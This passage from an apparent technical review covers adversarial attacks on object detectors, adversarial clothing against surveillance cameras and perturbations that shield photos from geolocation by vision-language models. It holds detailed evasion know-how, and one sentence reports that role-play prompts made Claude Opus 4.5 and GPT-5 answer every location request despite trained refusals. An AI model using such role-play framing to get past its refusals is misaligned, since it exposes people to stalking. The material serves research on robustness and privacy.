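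This reasoning fails if no mask covers the whole patch, or if covering the patch also hides too much of the object. The second problem is serious for clothing. In the YOLO tests in *AdROD*, ObjectSeeker reduced the success rate of a square patch on people from 58.7% to 33.6%, but patches on cars succeeded in about 90% of cases with or without it. These results are consistent with the certificate, which doesn't cover objects that the detector misses under the masks. ObjectSeeker lowered clean mAP only slightly, from 56.2% to 55.7%, but it took 97 times as long as the undefended detector.

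### Attacks optimised against the defence

A defence without a certificate can look strong because it was tested only against attacks that weren't designed to beat it. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its loss. If the defence raises an alarm, the attacker minimises the alarm's score together with the detector's confidence in the pedestrian. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the loss over many random versions of it, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera views.

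Chen and colleagues tested their consistency check in this way. Their adaptive attack damages both models and adds a term that rewards similar proposals:

$$L_{total}=\beta L_{con}+(1-\beta)(L_{det}+L_{seg})$$

L_con measures how similar the two models' proposals are before non-maximum suppression (NMS), and β sets its weight. The consistency score was 0.91 for clean photos and 0.1 under an attack on the detector alone, and it rose to 0.52 when the attack included L_con. The check still had an AUC of 0.95 with β at 0.995. The clean accuracies in this test match those of a RetinaNet paired with Mask R-CNN, so the result doesn't directly apply to Faster R-CNN.

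This attack also makes the attacker's task unnecessarily hard, because two models that each report many false objects rarely agree. A more natural attack would hide the same pedestrian from both models. If each model then finds the same nine of ten objects, C is exactly 1. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack, but the strong transfer between their best pairs suggests that it might not be difficult.

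The adaptive tests of AdROD also appear to use the YOLO version. The attacker knew everything except the random numbers in use. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for a patch that ignored the defence. Penalising disagreement between the generated detectors did not improve the attack. But when the attacker averaged over ten generated detectors instead of two, the patch's success rate on the undefended model also fell, from 62% to 22%, apparently because the optimisation no longer found good patches. A better optimiser or a larger pattern might therefore succeed more often than the attacks in these tests.

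In their main experiments, Li and colleagues computed attacks against Faster R-CNN alone, without their scene check, and Görnhardt and colleagues likewise used standard attacks on the detector. Both sets of AUC figures therefore apply to attackers who don't try to evade the defence. The coded outputs look particularly vulnerable because every step of the decoder is differentiable, so an attacker could add the correction to the loss and push it back to normal.

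### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues protected Faster R-CNN with FNC and pasted patches on photos of people. The side of each patch was 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, so on a box of 100 by 240 pixels, the patch is 52 pixels wide and covers 11% of the box. At this size, average precision with FNC was above 53% even under an adaptive attack, while the undefended detector fell to 37.3%.

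They then made the sides up to 1.5 times as long, which raises the coverage in the example to 25%. Average precision stayed above 60% against patches designed without accounting for FNC, but FNC's advantage disappeared against adaptive patches. All patches had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, so the larger ones gave the attacker no more pixels to adjust. But the detector works on images of 416 by 416 pixels, which preserve more of a large patch's detail.

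Clothing can cover more of the body than a carried board. Zhang and colleagues optimised a shirt and trousers on a simulated body against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: undefended, adversarially trained, and defended with FNC. They also optimised clothes against the undefended version alone. Two people wearing the clothes then turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. IDBD combines entropy with pixel differences, APE detects and clips unusual features, UDF adds a trained frame around the image, and NAPGuard is a model trained to find patches.

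| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |

In the first column, adversarial training stopped nearly all attacks with strongly patterned clothes, even though its training had used only faint noise of up to 4 brightness levels. It failed once attackers included it in the optimisation. Clothes made against adversarial training alone succeeded against it in 76.6% of frames, but in only 46.9% against FNC. The combined set was less successful against adversarial training but worked against everything tested.

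Seven of the nine defences played no part in the optimisation, so the clothes defeated them through transfer. An attacker would not have to know which of them a camera uses. SAC and NAPGuard have the same rates as no defence, which suggests that neither detected anything to remove. Jedi had been the best defence against these clothes in simulation, where average precision was 17.2%, but it came fifth on film. Zhang and colleagues attribute its simulated result to unrealistic rendering.

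The rates are all multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames of two people. The attack succeeds in a frame if no person box with a confidence above 0.5 has an IoU above 0.5 with the wearer, so frames with a badly placed box can also count as successes. The filmed tests had no control with ordinary clothes. Still, the detector with adversarial training missed the wearer of one set of clothes in only 5.5% of frames, so the filming conditions alone can't explain the high rates.

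Zhang and colleagues used only Faster R-CNN in their filmed tests. In simulation, they also tested FCOS, a one-stage detector. Clothes optimised against FCOS cut its average precision to below 7% with every defence they tested.

These defences fail when the pattern covers most of the object. Removing the pattern also removes most of the person, and a defence that looks for a small odd area is not suited to a pattern as large as the object. The detector also has fewer ordinary features to use, and some of the pattern is visible from every direction. The results by viewing angle fit this explanation. When the wearer of the clothes faced the camera, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, where less of the pattern was visible.

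## What evasion means for camera surveillance

Tests of adversarial clothing usually count a frame as a success if the detector returns no matching person box. In a surveillance system, some of the programs that use that box cannot work without it, but the system normally stores the video either way. A shirt that defeats the detector can therefore prevent an automatic alert about its wearer and still leave a clear picture for anyone who watches the video.

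### What depends on the person box

Suppose a man in a patterned shirt crosses a square in front of a camera. A surveillance system may process the video in five steps:

1. A detector such as Faster R-CNN returns a box for every person in each frame.
2. A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into a path.
3. Other models try to identify the person, often by finding the face and comparing it with a list of known faces.
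4. A rule triggers an alert, for example if someone enters a closed area or lies on the ground.
5. The system saves a searchable record with the time, the place and a description.

The tracker can often continue a person's path when the detector misses them in a single frame, but if the detector misses them in every frame, they have no path, trigger no alert that needs a person box and leave no record to search. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* describes the same effect for cars. Without a box, nobody can look up the car later, link it to other records or place it on a route.

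But the recording remains, and as Bitdefender points out, a human watching the video would still see the car. If a shop on the square reports a theft, an officer who knows roughly when it happened can find the man in the video, and his unusual shirt will make him easier to follow.

A conspicuous shirt can also help an automatic search. US police have used cameras from Flock, a company best known for reading number plates, to search for people by description, such as someone in an orange vest. *404 Media* found at least hundreds of such searches, according to Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). A man the detector misses might not appear in the results. But a second camera may detect him from an angle where the pattern fails, and few other people will be wearing that shirt.

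The operator can also run a newer detector on stored video a year later, when the pattern in that video can no longer be changed to fool it. Evasion methods can stop working over time. Adam Harvey developed CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs against face detection, in 2010, and Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that he now warns that those looks no longer work.

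### Person detection, face detection and face recognition

Public claims about adversarial clothing often confuse three tasks. Person detection finds a human body, face detection finds a face, and face recognition works out whose face it is. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* says the right garment can make its wearer invisible to face recognition software, and mentions patterns that make software mistake people for animals. Mistaking a person for an animal is an object detection error and need not affect face recognition.

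Face detection is the first step in automated face recognition, as Adam Harvey Studio explains. A system that runs its face detector on the whole frame can still find a face when its person detector misses the wearer. The Italian brand Cap_able makes knitwear that targets person detection, and Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* notes that cameras can still recognise wearers when only their face is in the frame.

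A person can evade face recognition and still be detected as a human. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter tried on glasses that block or reflect infrared light. Her iPhone no longer recognised her, but a home security camera still sent an alert that it had detected a human.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, attacked face detection with small printed patches on the cheeks. They had no access to the models they wanted to fool, so they computed heat maps of the image areas that several public face detectors rely on. They merged the maps, much as R-AP combined perturbations from several backbones, and designed the patches to draw the models' attention away from the face.

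Ma and colleagues tested the patches with 17 participants on four makes of smartphone, a laptop and a surveillance camera that also measures temperature. The devices ran commercial software, including the phones' own camera apps and the payment app Alipay. The researchers report that the patches disabled face detection on these systems, even when participants wore hats or glasses.

This is better evidence of transfer than a test on public models alone. It is weaker evidence about street surveillance, because only one of the six devices was a surveillance camera, and people usually hold a phone much closer to their face than a street camera would be. The patches also leave the body uncovered, so a person detector could still detect the wearer.

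Face recognition is also hard to judge from edited photos. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises in real life and compared their results with computing research. They conclude that digital perturbations work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

### How many detections an alarm needs

A miss rate per frame doesn't tell the wearer how likely an alarm is. Suppose a detector misses a person in 95% of frames, independently each time, and the person is in view for 100 frames, or four seconds at 25 frames per second. The chance of at least one detection is

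$$1-0.95^{100}=0.994$$

An alarm that reacts to a single detection would therefore almost certainly sound. An alarm that needs five detections in a row would almost never sound. If p is the chance of a detection in one frame, a run of five can begin at the first frame, or at any of the next 95 if the frame before it was a miss. When p is small, the chance of such a run is close to

$$p^5\,[1+95(1-p)]=0.05^5\cdot 91.25=0.0000285$$

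or about 1 in 35,000. An alarm that needs five detections anywhere in the 100 frames lies between the two, at 56%.

The table adds two measured success rates. The clothing by Zhou and colleagues worked against YOLOv3 in 86.2% of filmed frames. A printed T-shirt from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab had a 63% success rate in physical tests against YOLOv2, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*. All the alarm probabilities assume independent frames.

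| Misses per frame | At least one detection | Five detections in total | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% | 56% | 0.003% |
| 86.2% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

The same shirt can look excellent or useless depending on the alarm rule, which the wearer usually doesn't know.

Real frames are not independent, though. At 25 frames per second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves less than 6 cm between frames. The viewing angle, the light and the folds in the cloth barely change, so if the detector finds the person in one frame, it will probably find them in the next. This can change the result in either direction, even if the average miss rate stays at 95%:

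- The detector finds the person in every frame of one walk in twenty and in no frame of the others. The chance of at least one detection falls from 99.4% to 5%, but the chance of five in a row rises from almost nothing to 5%.
- The person turns sideways once during every walk, and the detector finds them in exactly those five frames. Both alarms now sound every time.

Someone who wants to know the risk needs results for whole walks, along with the alarm rule.

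### Avoiding detection without a pattern

In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a detector's confidence depends on where a person stands. They filmed a person for one minute at each of 72 combinations of distance, angle and camera height, and ran Faster R-CNN on the videos. They repeated this under different lighting.

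In the afternoon, the average confidence was at least 0.99 in all 72 positions. At night, with the camera 1.8 m high and the person 5 m away, the average was 1.0 at an angle of 0° but only 0.55 when the person stood side-on. With a detection threshold of 0.6, the detector would probably miss this person in many frames, even though they wore no adversarial pattern.

The averages may leave out some failures, because Shams and colleagues calculated them from the boxes labelled "person", and a frame without such a box has no confidence value to include. For YOLOv3, the average is 0.0 at some side-on positions, presumably because the detector returned no person box during the whole minute.

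Shams and colleagues then asked whether a pedestrian could use these weak spots. The pedestrian needs video of the scene, for example from a public live stream, and must know which detector the operator uses. They run that detector on the video, map its average confidence at each location and plan a route through the areas where confidence is low.

They tested the method on video from Shibuya Crossing, Broadway and Castro Street. The table shows how much lower the confidence was on the planned routes than on direct and random ones, averaged over the scenes:

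| Detector | Reduction in highest confidence | Reduction in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SSD | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| RTMDet | 0.08 | 0.09 |

These reductions are too small to hide most people. If the highest detection confidence on the direct route is 0.95, a reduction of 0.09 leaves 0.86, well above the usual thresholds. The method could help someone whose detection confidence is already near the threshold, but a map made in the afternoon may be of little use at night.

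As a countermeasure, Shams and colleagues propose a confidence threshold that varies with location. The operator could, for example, require a confidence of 0.6 in the middle of the square but only 0.45 in a dark corner. On Faster R-CNN, varying the threshold removed the advantage in highest confidence and cut the advantage in average confidence from 0.13 to 0.08. The share of people detected rose by 0.03. Lower thresholds may also let through more false boxes, so an operator would have to check the false-alarm rate in each area.

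### The adversarial clothing of 2026

The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square and underground station in Berlin. Weckert told Dezeen (*Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*) that he repeatedly generated a pattern, measured the detector's confidence and adjusted the pattern until the confidence collapsed. He tested the shirt on YOLO.

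Two reporters saw shirts hide people from object detectors. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes a camera whose software drew a box around him. The box disappeared when he held up the shirt and came back when he took it away. Gizmodo's *Trend alert is anti AI fashion this seasons hottest new look* reports a similar result with a browser-based detector, which found the people in the background but not the man in the shirt.

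These demonstrations show that the shirt can remove the detector's box around a person. But Koebler held the shirt in front of his body, so it may have worked partly by covering him. An ordinary shirt held up the same way would have been a useful control. Neither demonstration used the system at Kottbusser Tor.

Cap_able also tests its garments on YOLO. According to Digital Trends, the company says that versions of YOLO have mistaken its designs for animals or small figures. Such a label may prevent an alert about people, but a tracker may still be able to follow the bounding box. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab says its technology works despite Cap_able's clothes. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but both could be right, because YOLO detects objects and NtechLab's product recognizes faces.

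The German brand Urban Privacy prints fake faces on its clothes to give face detection more to process. Biometric Update's *T-shirts have become a facial recognition threat* describes a test with 100 face-printed T-shirts and eight wearers, in which three face detectors found the printed faces more than 99% of the time on average. But a system that checks every face against a list would still check the wearer's real one. Urban Privacy's experimental coat has infrared lamps around the hood to dazzle night-vision cameras, though Digital Trends notes that ordinary cameras may be unaffected.

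The Mozilla Foundation's review is one of the few tests by someone who doesn't sell the clothes. The reporter walked past an Imou home security camera, first in ordinary clothing and then in each product. All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo prevented the person alert. They failed against a second program, which estimates the position of the body and limbs. The comparison with ordinary clothing makes this test more useful than most demonstrations, but it used one wearer and one security camera. The review doesn't report how many times she repeated each walk or give a separate result for Cap_able.

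Security researcher Bill Swearingen has published much more test data for his project noRecognition, which reports 31.7 million digital tests against eleven models. Assodigitale points out that these tests simulated printing and filming and assumed full access to the models' weights. On a person detector taken from a real camera, the best result was 148 misses in 240 trials, or 61.7%. Sampling error alone makes this figure uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. On YOLOv5, the miss rate was 90%.

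According to a summary in hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), the eleven models include person detectors, face detectors and face recognition models, but not Faster R-CNN. The summary also describes a sensible control, a plain black garment covering the same area as the pattern. If the black garment produced 20% misses, for example, only about 42 points of the 61.7% would be due to the pattern.

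In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says he has evaded every model he tested. He has not found a single pattern that works on all of them, which a buyer would need.

At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, Swearingen also drove a patterned Toyota past a Flock camera. He says the camera raised no alert. Centrum.cz notes that this was one test on one camera, with no independent audit and no published logs. A test on a car also doesn't show whether a T-shirt would work.

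By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for his clothes, according to rawveg (2026), in *The Camouflage Hoodie*.

### What independent testing would have to add

Jennifer Bell, a researcher quoted in *The Guardian* and then by Digital Trends, says adversarial clothing products have not undergone independent real-world testing. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) calls them "mostly security theater" and says there is no reason to trust them without serious tests.

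Poor testing of adversarial attacks predates the current products. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticised physical tests of these attacks and warned that people who rely on badly tested attacks may face great danger. None of the studies it reviewed discussed participants' consent. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height, weight or way of wearing the clothes. The critics asked for tests with different body shapes, mobility aids and surroundings.

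Newer studies handle consent better. Ma and colleagues obtained permission from all 17 participants and approval from a review committee, and Shams and colleagues had approval to use public video. But no test of the 2026 garments described here compares several wearers in patterned and ordinary clothes on the same routes, using named detectors and reporting results for entire walks.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This may well help the patterns stay effective longer, but it also prevents outsiders from testing them. An independent laboratory could test them under a confidentiality agreement.

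### Intrusion, safety and the duty to test

One argument for evading cameras is that people cannot opt out of them. Rachele Didero, the founder of Cap_able, contrasts cameras with website cookies, which people can refuse. Some police searches on Flock cameras referred to a person's race or to signs of political affiliation, and someone at a lawful protest has good reason to avoid a search like that.

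Weckert objects to automatic analysis in particular. The software can detect a person lying on the ground and alert the police, which he fears will affect homeless people. The same alert could bring help to someone who has collapsed. A shirt that keeps the detector from marking its wearer as a person could prevent both outcomes, and the wearer can't choose in advance which one to prevent.

People who commit crimes could wear the clothes too. Ma and colleagues list evading surveillance and criminal investigation among the possible harmful uses of their patch. Stored video limits this harm because investigators can still watch it after a crime. Evasion is more harmful when a system has to react immediately, such as an alarm at a closed railway track.

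Clothing patterns that fool more than one detector create another safety problem. A pattern designed to evade a street camera could unintentionally hide the wearer from the detectors that cars use to find pedestrians. Other sensors, such as radar, may still detect the wearer, but pedestrians' safety should not depend on that.

Operators have a duty to test their systems whether or not evasion is justified. Faster R-CNN's low confidence in detecting a side-on person at night would matter to anyone who relies on an alarm, even if nobody wore an adversarial shirt. An operator should know how often the system misses ordinary people at each location and time of day, and how often it raises false alarms about them. Publishing those figures would also let residents judge whether the cameras are worth the intrusion.

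### What the law covers

According to Assodigitale, the EU AI Act has generally banned real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement since 2 February 2025. The closed list of exceptions includes imminent threats to life, suspects in listed serious crimes, and searches for certain victims and missing people.

The Act defines biometric identification as establishing who someone is by comparing their biometric data with data in a database. A detector that only returns a box labelled "person" makes no such comparison, so on a plain reading the ban doesn't cover it. The same is true of an alert that someone is lying on the ground or a search for an orange vest. The ban can apply if the system passes the person's face to a recognition model and compares it with a watch list in real time. The Act treats face searches of recorded video as high-risk rather than banning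 them outright.

The clothes therefore work mainly against a function that the ban does not cover. If the cameras at Kottbusser Tor only detect people, objects and behaviour, as Koebler's description suggests, police law and data protection law govern their use instead. EU data protection rules apply to video of identifiable people whether or not a detector finds them.

The rules on evading cameras depend on the country and the method. In the Czech Republic, no rule directly forbids wrapping a car in an adversarial pattern, according to Centrum.cz, but the owner must register a change of colour within ten days and keep the number plate visible and readable. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told *The Guardian* that if clothing could reliably evade cameras, the issue could quickly become political and end in a ban, as The Week reports.

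## Protecting shared photos from automatic analysis

The Stealth algorithm and SocialGuard both alter a photo before upload so that an object detector finds nothing in it. The privacy case for doing this rests on four premises:

- **Automation.** Whoever analyses the photo relies on a model and doesn't look at it themselves.
- **Effect.** The perturbation fools that model.
- **Upload.** The effect survives the changes that a platform makes to the file.
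- **Time.** The effect also survives the models that the analyst adopts later.

The analyst doesn't learn what the photo shows if all four premises hold, but may learn it if any one fails. Even if each premise had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

### Who looks at the photo

A faint perturbation hides nothing from people, so it can protect a photo only from analysts who rely on software. A company that profiles millions of users can't pay staff to view every picture, but a stalker interested in one person will look at the photo directly. Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, cite a figure of more than 1.8 billion new photos a day on social networks. They want to make analysis on that scale harder and don't try to stop human viewers.

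A company may be able to learn what a photo shows without analyzing its pixels. Rajabi and colleagues assume that the platform has no metadata or other information, but a real platform often has the caption, the tagged friends and the time of upload. A caption such as "Anna's birthday in Rimini" reveals the person and the place even if the perturbation works perfectly.

### Fooling a model the user has never seen

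Rajabi and colleagues also list what a practical method needs. It must work without the platform's help, for a user who doesn't know the platform's model, can't query it and may not even know which classes it distinguishes. Friends must still recognise the photo, and the owner must be able to restore the original. The method should also need little computation and storage. Users without access to the platform's model can't compute its gradient, so to use Stealth they would have to craft the perturbation on another model and rely on it transferring to the platform's.

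They propose two methods against face recognition:

- **Universal ensemble perturbation (UEP).** The program uses three small networks, each with only ten classes, and computes a universal perturbation that fools all of them, so the user has to store only one pattern.
- **k-randomized transparent image overlays (k-RTIO).** The program lays semi-transparent images over the photo. A secret key and a small stock of overlay images produce a different pattern for each photo, and the owner can later remove it. The user doesn't have to train a network.

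UEP succeeded in more than 85% of cases and k-RTIO in more than 90%, in tests that included the commercial service Clarifai and the face recognition model DeepFace. These are high rates for methods with no access to the target. But the changes are visible, which is one reason the owner needs a way to reverse them. Rajabi and colleagues also found a countermeasure that works against UEP. Using one pattern for many photos probably makes UEP easier to attack, since an analyst could average the photos to blur the scenes and reveal the pattern.

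The success rates are also for single photos. If k-RTIO has a 90% chance of protecting each photo, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 photos in an album escape recognition is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. One recognised face may be enough to link the account to a name.

### What resizing and JPEG compression do

Platforms often shrink and recompress photos. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, much as a camera does when it photographs a printed pattern from farther away. Halving a photo's width and height halves the amplitude of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, but hardly changes a smooth pattern that spans dozens of pixels.

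JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number. At a quality setting of 85, the usual table for brightness has a step of 5 for the coarsest pattern and 30 for the finest.

Suppose a perturbation adds 4 to the strength of both waves:

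- **Coarse wave, originally 0.** 4/5 = 0.8 rounds to 1, and the decoded strength is 5. The change survives.
- **Fine wave, originally 0.** 4/30 = 0.13 rounds to 0. The change is gone.
- **Fine wave, originally 14.** 18/30 = 0.6 rounds to 1, and the decoded strength is 30. Without the perturbation, it would have been 0.

Compression erases some parts of a perturbation and exaggerates others, so the perturbation no longer follows the gradient closely. This affects faint, fine-grained perturbations most. An attacker can account for this by including the expected changes in the optimisation, as with printed patterns. For example, UEP trains its local networks at different resolutions so that the platform can't weaken the pattern just by shrinking the photo.

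### A game in which the analyst moves last

A published photo, like stored surveillance video, stays the same while the models improve. The analyst can blur the photo, retrain the model, switch to another model or combine several.

In *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (2017), Oh, Fritz and Schiele treated part of this contest as a game between a user and a recogniser. The user picks a perturbation i, and the recogniser picks a way j of processing the photo, such as blurring, resizing or shifting it, or adding noise. Both know the options, but neither knows the other's choice. The recogniser's payoff p_ij is the share of people it identifies, and the user's payoff is 1 − p_ij.

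Both can choose at random. If the user picks perturbation i with probability u_i, and the recogniser picks processing j with probability r_j, the user looks for the probabilities that solve

$$\min_u\max_r\sum_{i,j}u_i\,r_j\,p_{ij}$$

The solution puts a ceiling on the average recognition rate, whatever the recogniser does within the rules. The table gives made-up recognition rates:

| | No processing | Blur |
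|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A, computed for the untouched photo | 10% | 60% |
| Perturbation B, computed to withstand blur | 40% | 20% |

A user who always chooses perturbation A risks a recognition rate of 60%, and one who always chooses B risks 40%. If the user chooses A with probability 2/7 and B otherwise, the rate is 31.4% whether or not the recogniser blurs the photo. Choosing randomly helps because the recogniser can't prepare for one particular perturbation.

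But the guarantee covers only the options in the table. Oh and colleagues assume that both sides know a single, fixed recognition model, and acknowledge that this knowledge may be unrealistic. If the analyst adds a new model that identifies 70% of people under either perturbation, the ceiling on the identification rate rises to 70%.

The analyst can also try both kinds of processing on the same photo. With the user's best mixture, at least one of the two attempts would be right for at least 45.7% of photos (2/7 of 60% plus 5/7 of 40%). The analyst would have to work out which answer to trust, perhaps from the model's confidence or from other photos of the same person. Oh and colleagues' method is useful for choosing among known options, but it doesn't guarantee protection for a photo that will stay online for ten years.

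### When the analyst can ask questions

A Faster R-CNN trained on COCO can detect 80 kinds of objects, but it can't identify a street, an illness or the name on an identity card. Vision-language models can answer ordinary-language questions about all three from an image. So a photo in which Faster R-CNN draws no boxes, which gives it a perfect privacy insurance (PI) score, may still reveal where its owner lives.

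Location is the best-studied case. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, without famous landmarks or other direct signs of the location. They had a model first list the visual clues and then narrow the location down from region to coordinates. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the photos within 1 km of the true location and 58.48% within 25 km, for about 17 cents per photo.

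Model providers train their systems to refuse some of these requests, but that protection is weak. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 29.03% of direct requests for coordinates. With the right role-play prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both answered every time.

### GeoShield and the models that came after it

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, developed a perturbation specifically against location questions. The program works in three steps:

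1. A vision-language model describes the photo without mentioning anything that reveals the place. A text encoder turns the description into a vector d. Subtracting d from the photo's own vector leaves a rough estimate g of its geographical content.
2. The model names revealing objects, such as a television tower. A detector finds them, and an image encoder turns each region k into a vector b_k.
3. The program changes the photo so that its new vector v moves away from the geographical content and stays close to the neutral description.

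In simplified form, with S for the similarity of two vectors, the program minimises

$$S(v,g)+\alpha\sum_k S(v,b_k)-\beta\,S(v,d)$$

The weights α and β balance the three terms. The program computes v for random crops of different sizes so that the perturbation also works on large photos. It changes no colour value by more than 8 levels. It uses three public image encoders from the CLIP family as substitutes for the analyst's model.

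Perturbing 1,602 Google Street View images reduced the share that GPT-4o located within 1 km from 7.3% to 1.1%. Gemini-2.5's share fell less, from 8.7% to 4.7%. The perturbation still increased location errors after JPEG compression and blur at a wide range of strengths, which supports the idea of perturbing photos before uploading them.

Two groups have since tested the method on newer models. One is Wang and colleagues, and the other is Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*. The last column shows the share of correct answers that GeoShield removed:

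| Tested by | Model | Counted as correct | No protection | GeoShield | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Within 25 km | 17.7% | 2.9% | 84% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | Within 25 km | 21.9% | 13.0% | 41% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Right city | 39.5% | 17.1% | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Right city | 51.3% | 33.2% | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Within 25 km | 59.25% | 48.18% | 19% |
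| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Within 25 km | 56.82% | 50.91% | 10% |

The three groups used different photos, so newer models don't explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues think everyday photos are also harder to protect than street views. Still, the difference is a serious problem for the time premise. GeoShield doesn't adapt its perturbation to the model under attack, so a photo protected in 2025 would carry much the same pattern when the newer models analyze it.

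### Steering a photo towards a false location

The method by Wang and colleagues, from September 2026, alters photos inside a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It converts the photo into the model's compressed internal representation, adds noise and then removes it. At each step, it decodes the image and passes it to GeoCLIP, a public model that matches photos with coordinates. It then adjusts the representation to increase GeoCLIP's similarity score between the image and a false location. Two further loss terms keep surfaces smooth and edges in place. One photo takes about two minutes on a high-end graphics card.

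The results depend strongly on how much precision the analyst needs. In the table, each cell gives the accuracy before and after protection:

| Photos | Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private settings, people visible | GPT-5 | 19.09% → 2.28% | 59.25% → 33.18% |
| Private settings, people visible | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.39% → 2.28% | 56.82% → 35.61% |
| Private settings, no people | GPT-5 | 20.79% → 3.96% | 78.22% → 63.37% |
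| Private settings, no people | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.84% → 3.96% | 77.23% → 60.40% |
| Street views | GPT-5 | 5.05% → 2.02% | 20.20% → 14.14% |
| Street views | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.08% → 2.02% | 21.21% → 11.11% |

The protection is substantial for people who want to hide their street but much weaker for those who want to hide their city. The percentages match samples of about 100 photos for the private settings without people and 99 for the street views. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 1 km result on street views is therefore a drop from eight photos to two.

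Wang and colleagues emphasise the average location error, which a few large errors can inflate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, protection raised the average error on the photos with people from 31 km to 343 km, but the median rose only from 18 km to 26 km, so the model's guess for a typical photo was still close to the right city.

They also tested what happens when the photo passes through a platform or an analyst tries to clean it. For the platform, they resized the photos to 1,080 pixels and compressed them at a JPEG quality of 85. For the analyst, they used DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model in the hope of removing the perturbation too. The table gives the share of photos placed within 1 km, without and with protection:

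| Treatment | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00% / 0.00% | 23.33% / 0.00% |
| Resizing and JPEG | 20.00% / 3.33% | 23.33% / 10.00% |
| DiffPure | 6.67% / 3.33% | 20.00% / 13.33% |

Because the average error grew, Wang and colleagues conclude that resizing and compression slightly strengthen their defence. The street-level results suggest the opposite. DiffPure undid more than half of the protection against Claude Opus 4.5. The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Wang and colleagues say these tests used the 150 most fragile photos, but most of the percentages are multiples of 1/30, so the effective sample may be only 30, in which case one photo would shift a rate by 3.3 points.

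Analysts can also combine evidence from several models or photos. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to merge five models' answers, city-level and regional accuracy improved, but the average error was still seven times as large as for unprotected photos. Merging three unprotected photos taken near each other raised accuracy within 1 km to as much as 33.33%.

### Editing the revealing detail

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues argued that perturbing the whole photo is often the wrong approach, because the detail that reveals the location tends to be small and unimportant to the picture. In their example, a small sign in Khmer script places a scene in Cambodia. Changing the sign barely affects the photo and removes the original text, so even later models cannot read it.

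The GeoCloak system works in rounds. A vision-language model lists the details that reveal the photo's location and scores each on how precisely it identifies the place. The system starts with the detail that has the highest score per unit of area, so a sign with a score of 1.0 that fills 1% of the image comes long before a row of houses with a score of 0.6 that fills 30%. An image editor then replaces the text or object, erases it, changes the style of the background or adds a misleading detail. If the edit alters the main subject or changes the image too much, the system reverses it. Otherwise, the model tries to locate the photo again, and the process repeats until the model fails or the system reaches its limit of 20 rounds. The system uses adversarial perturbation only for features that are hard to edit, such as the architecture of a whole street.

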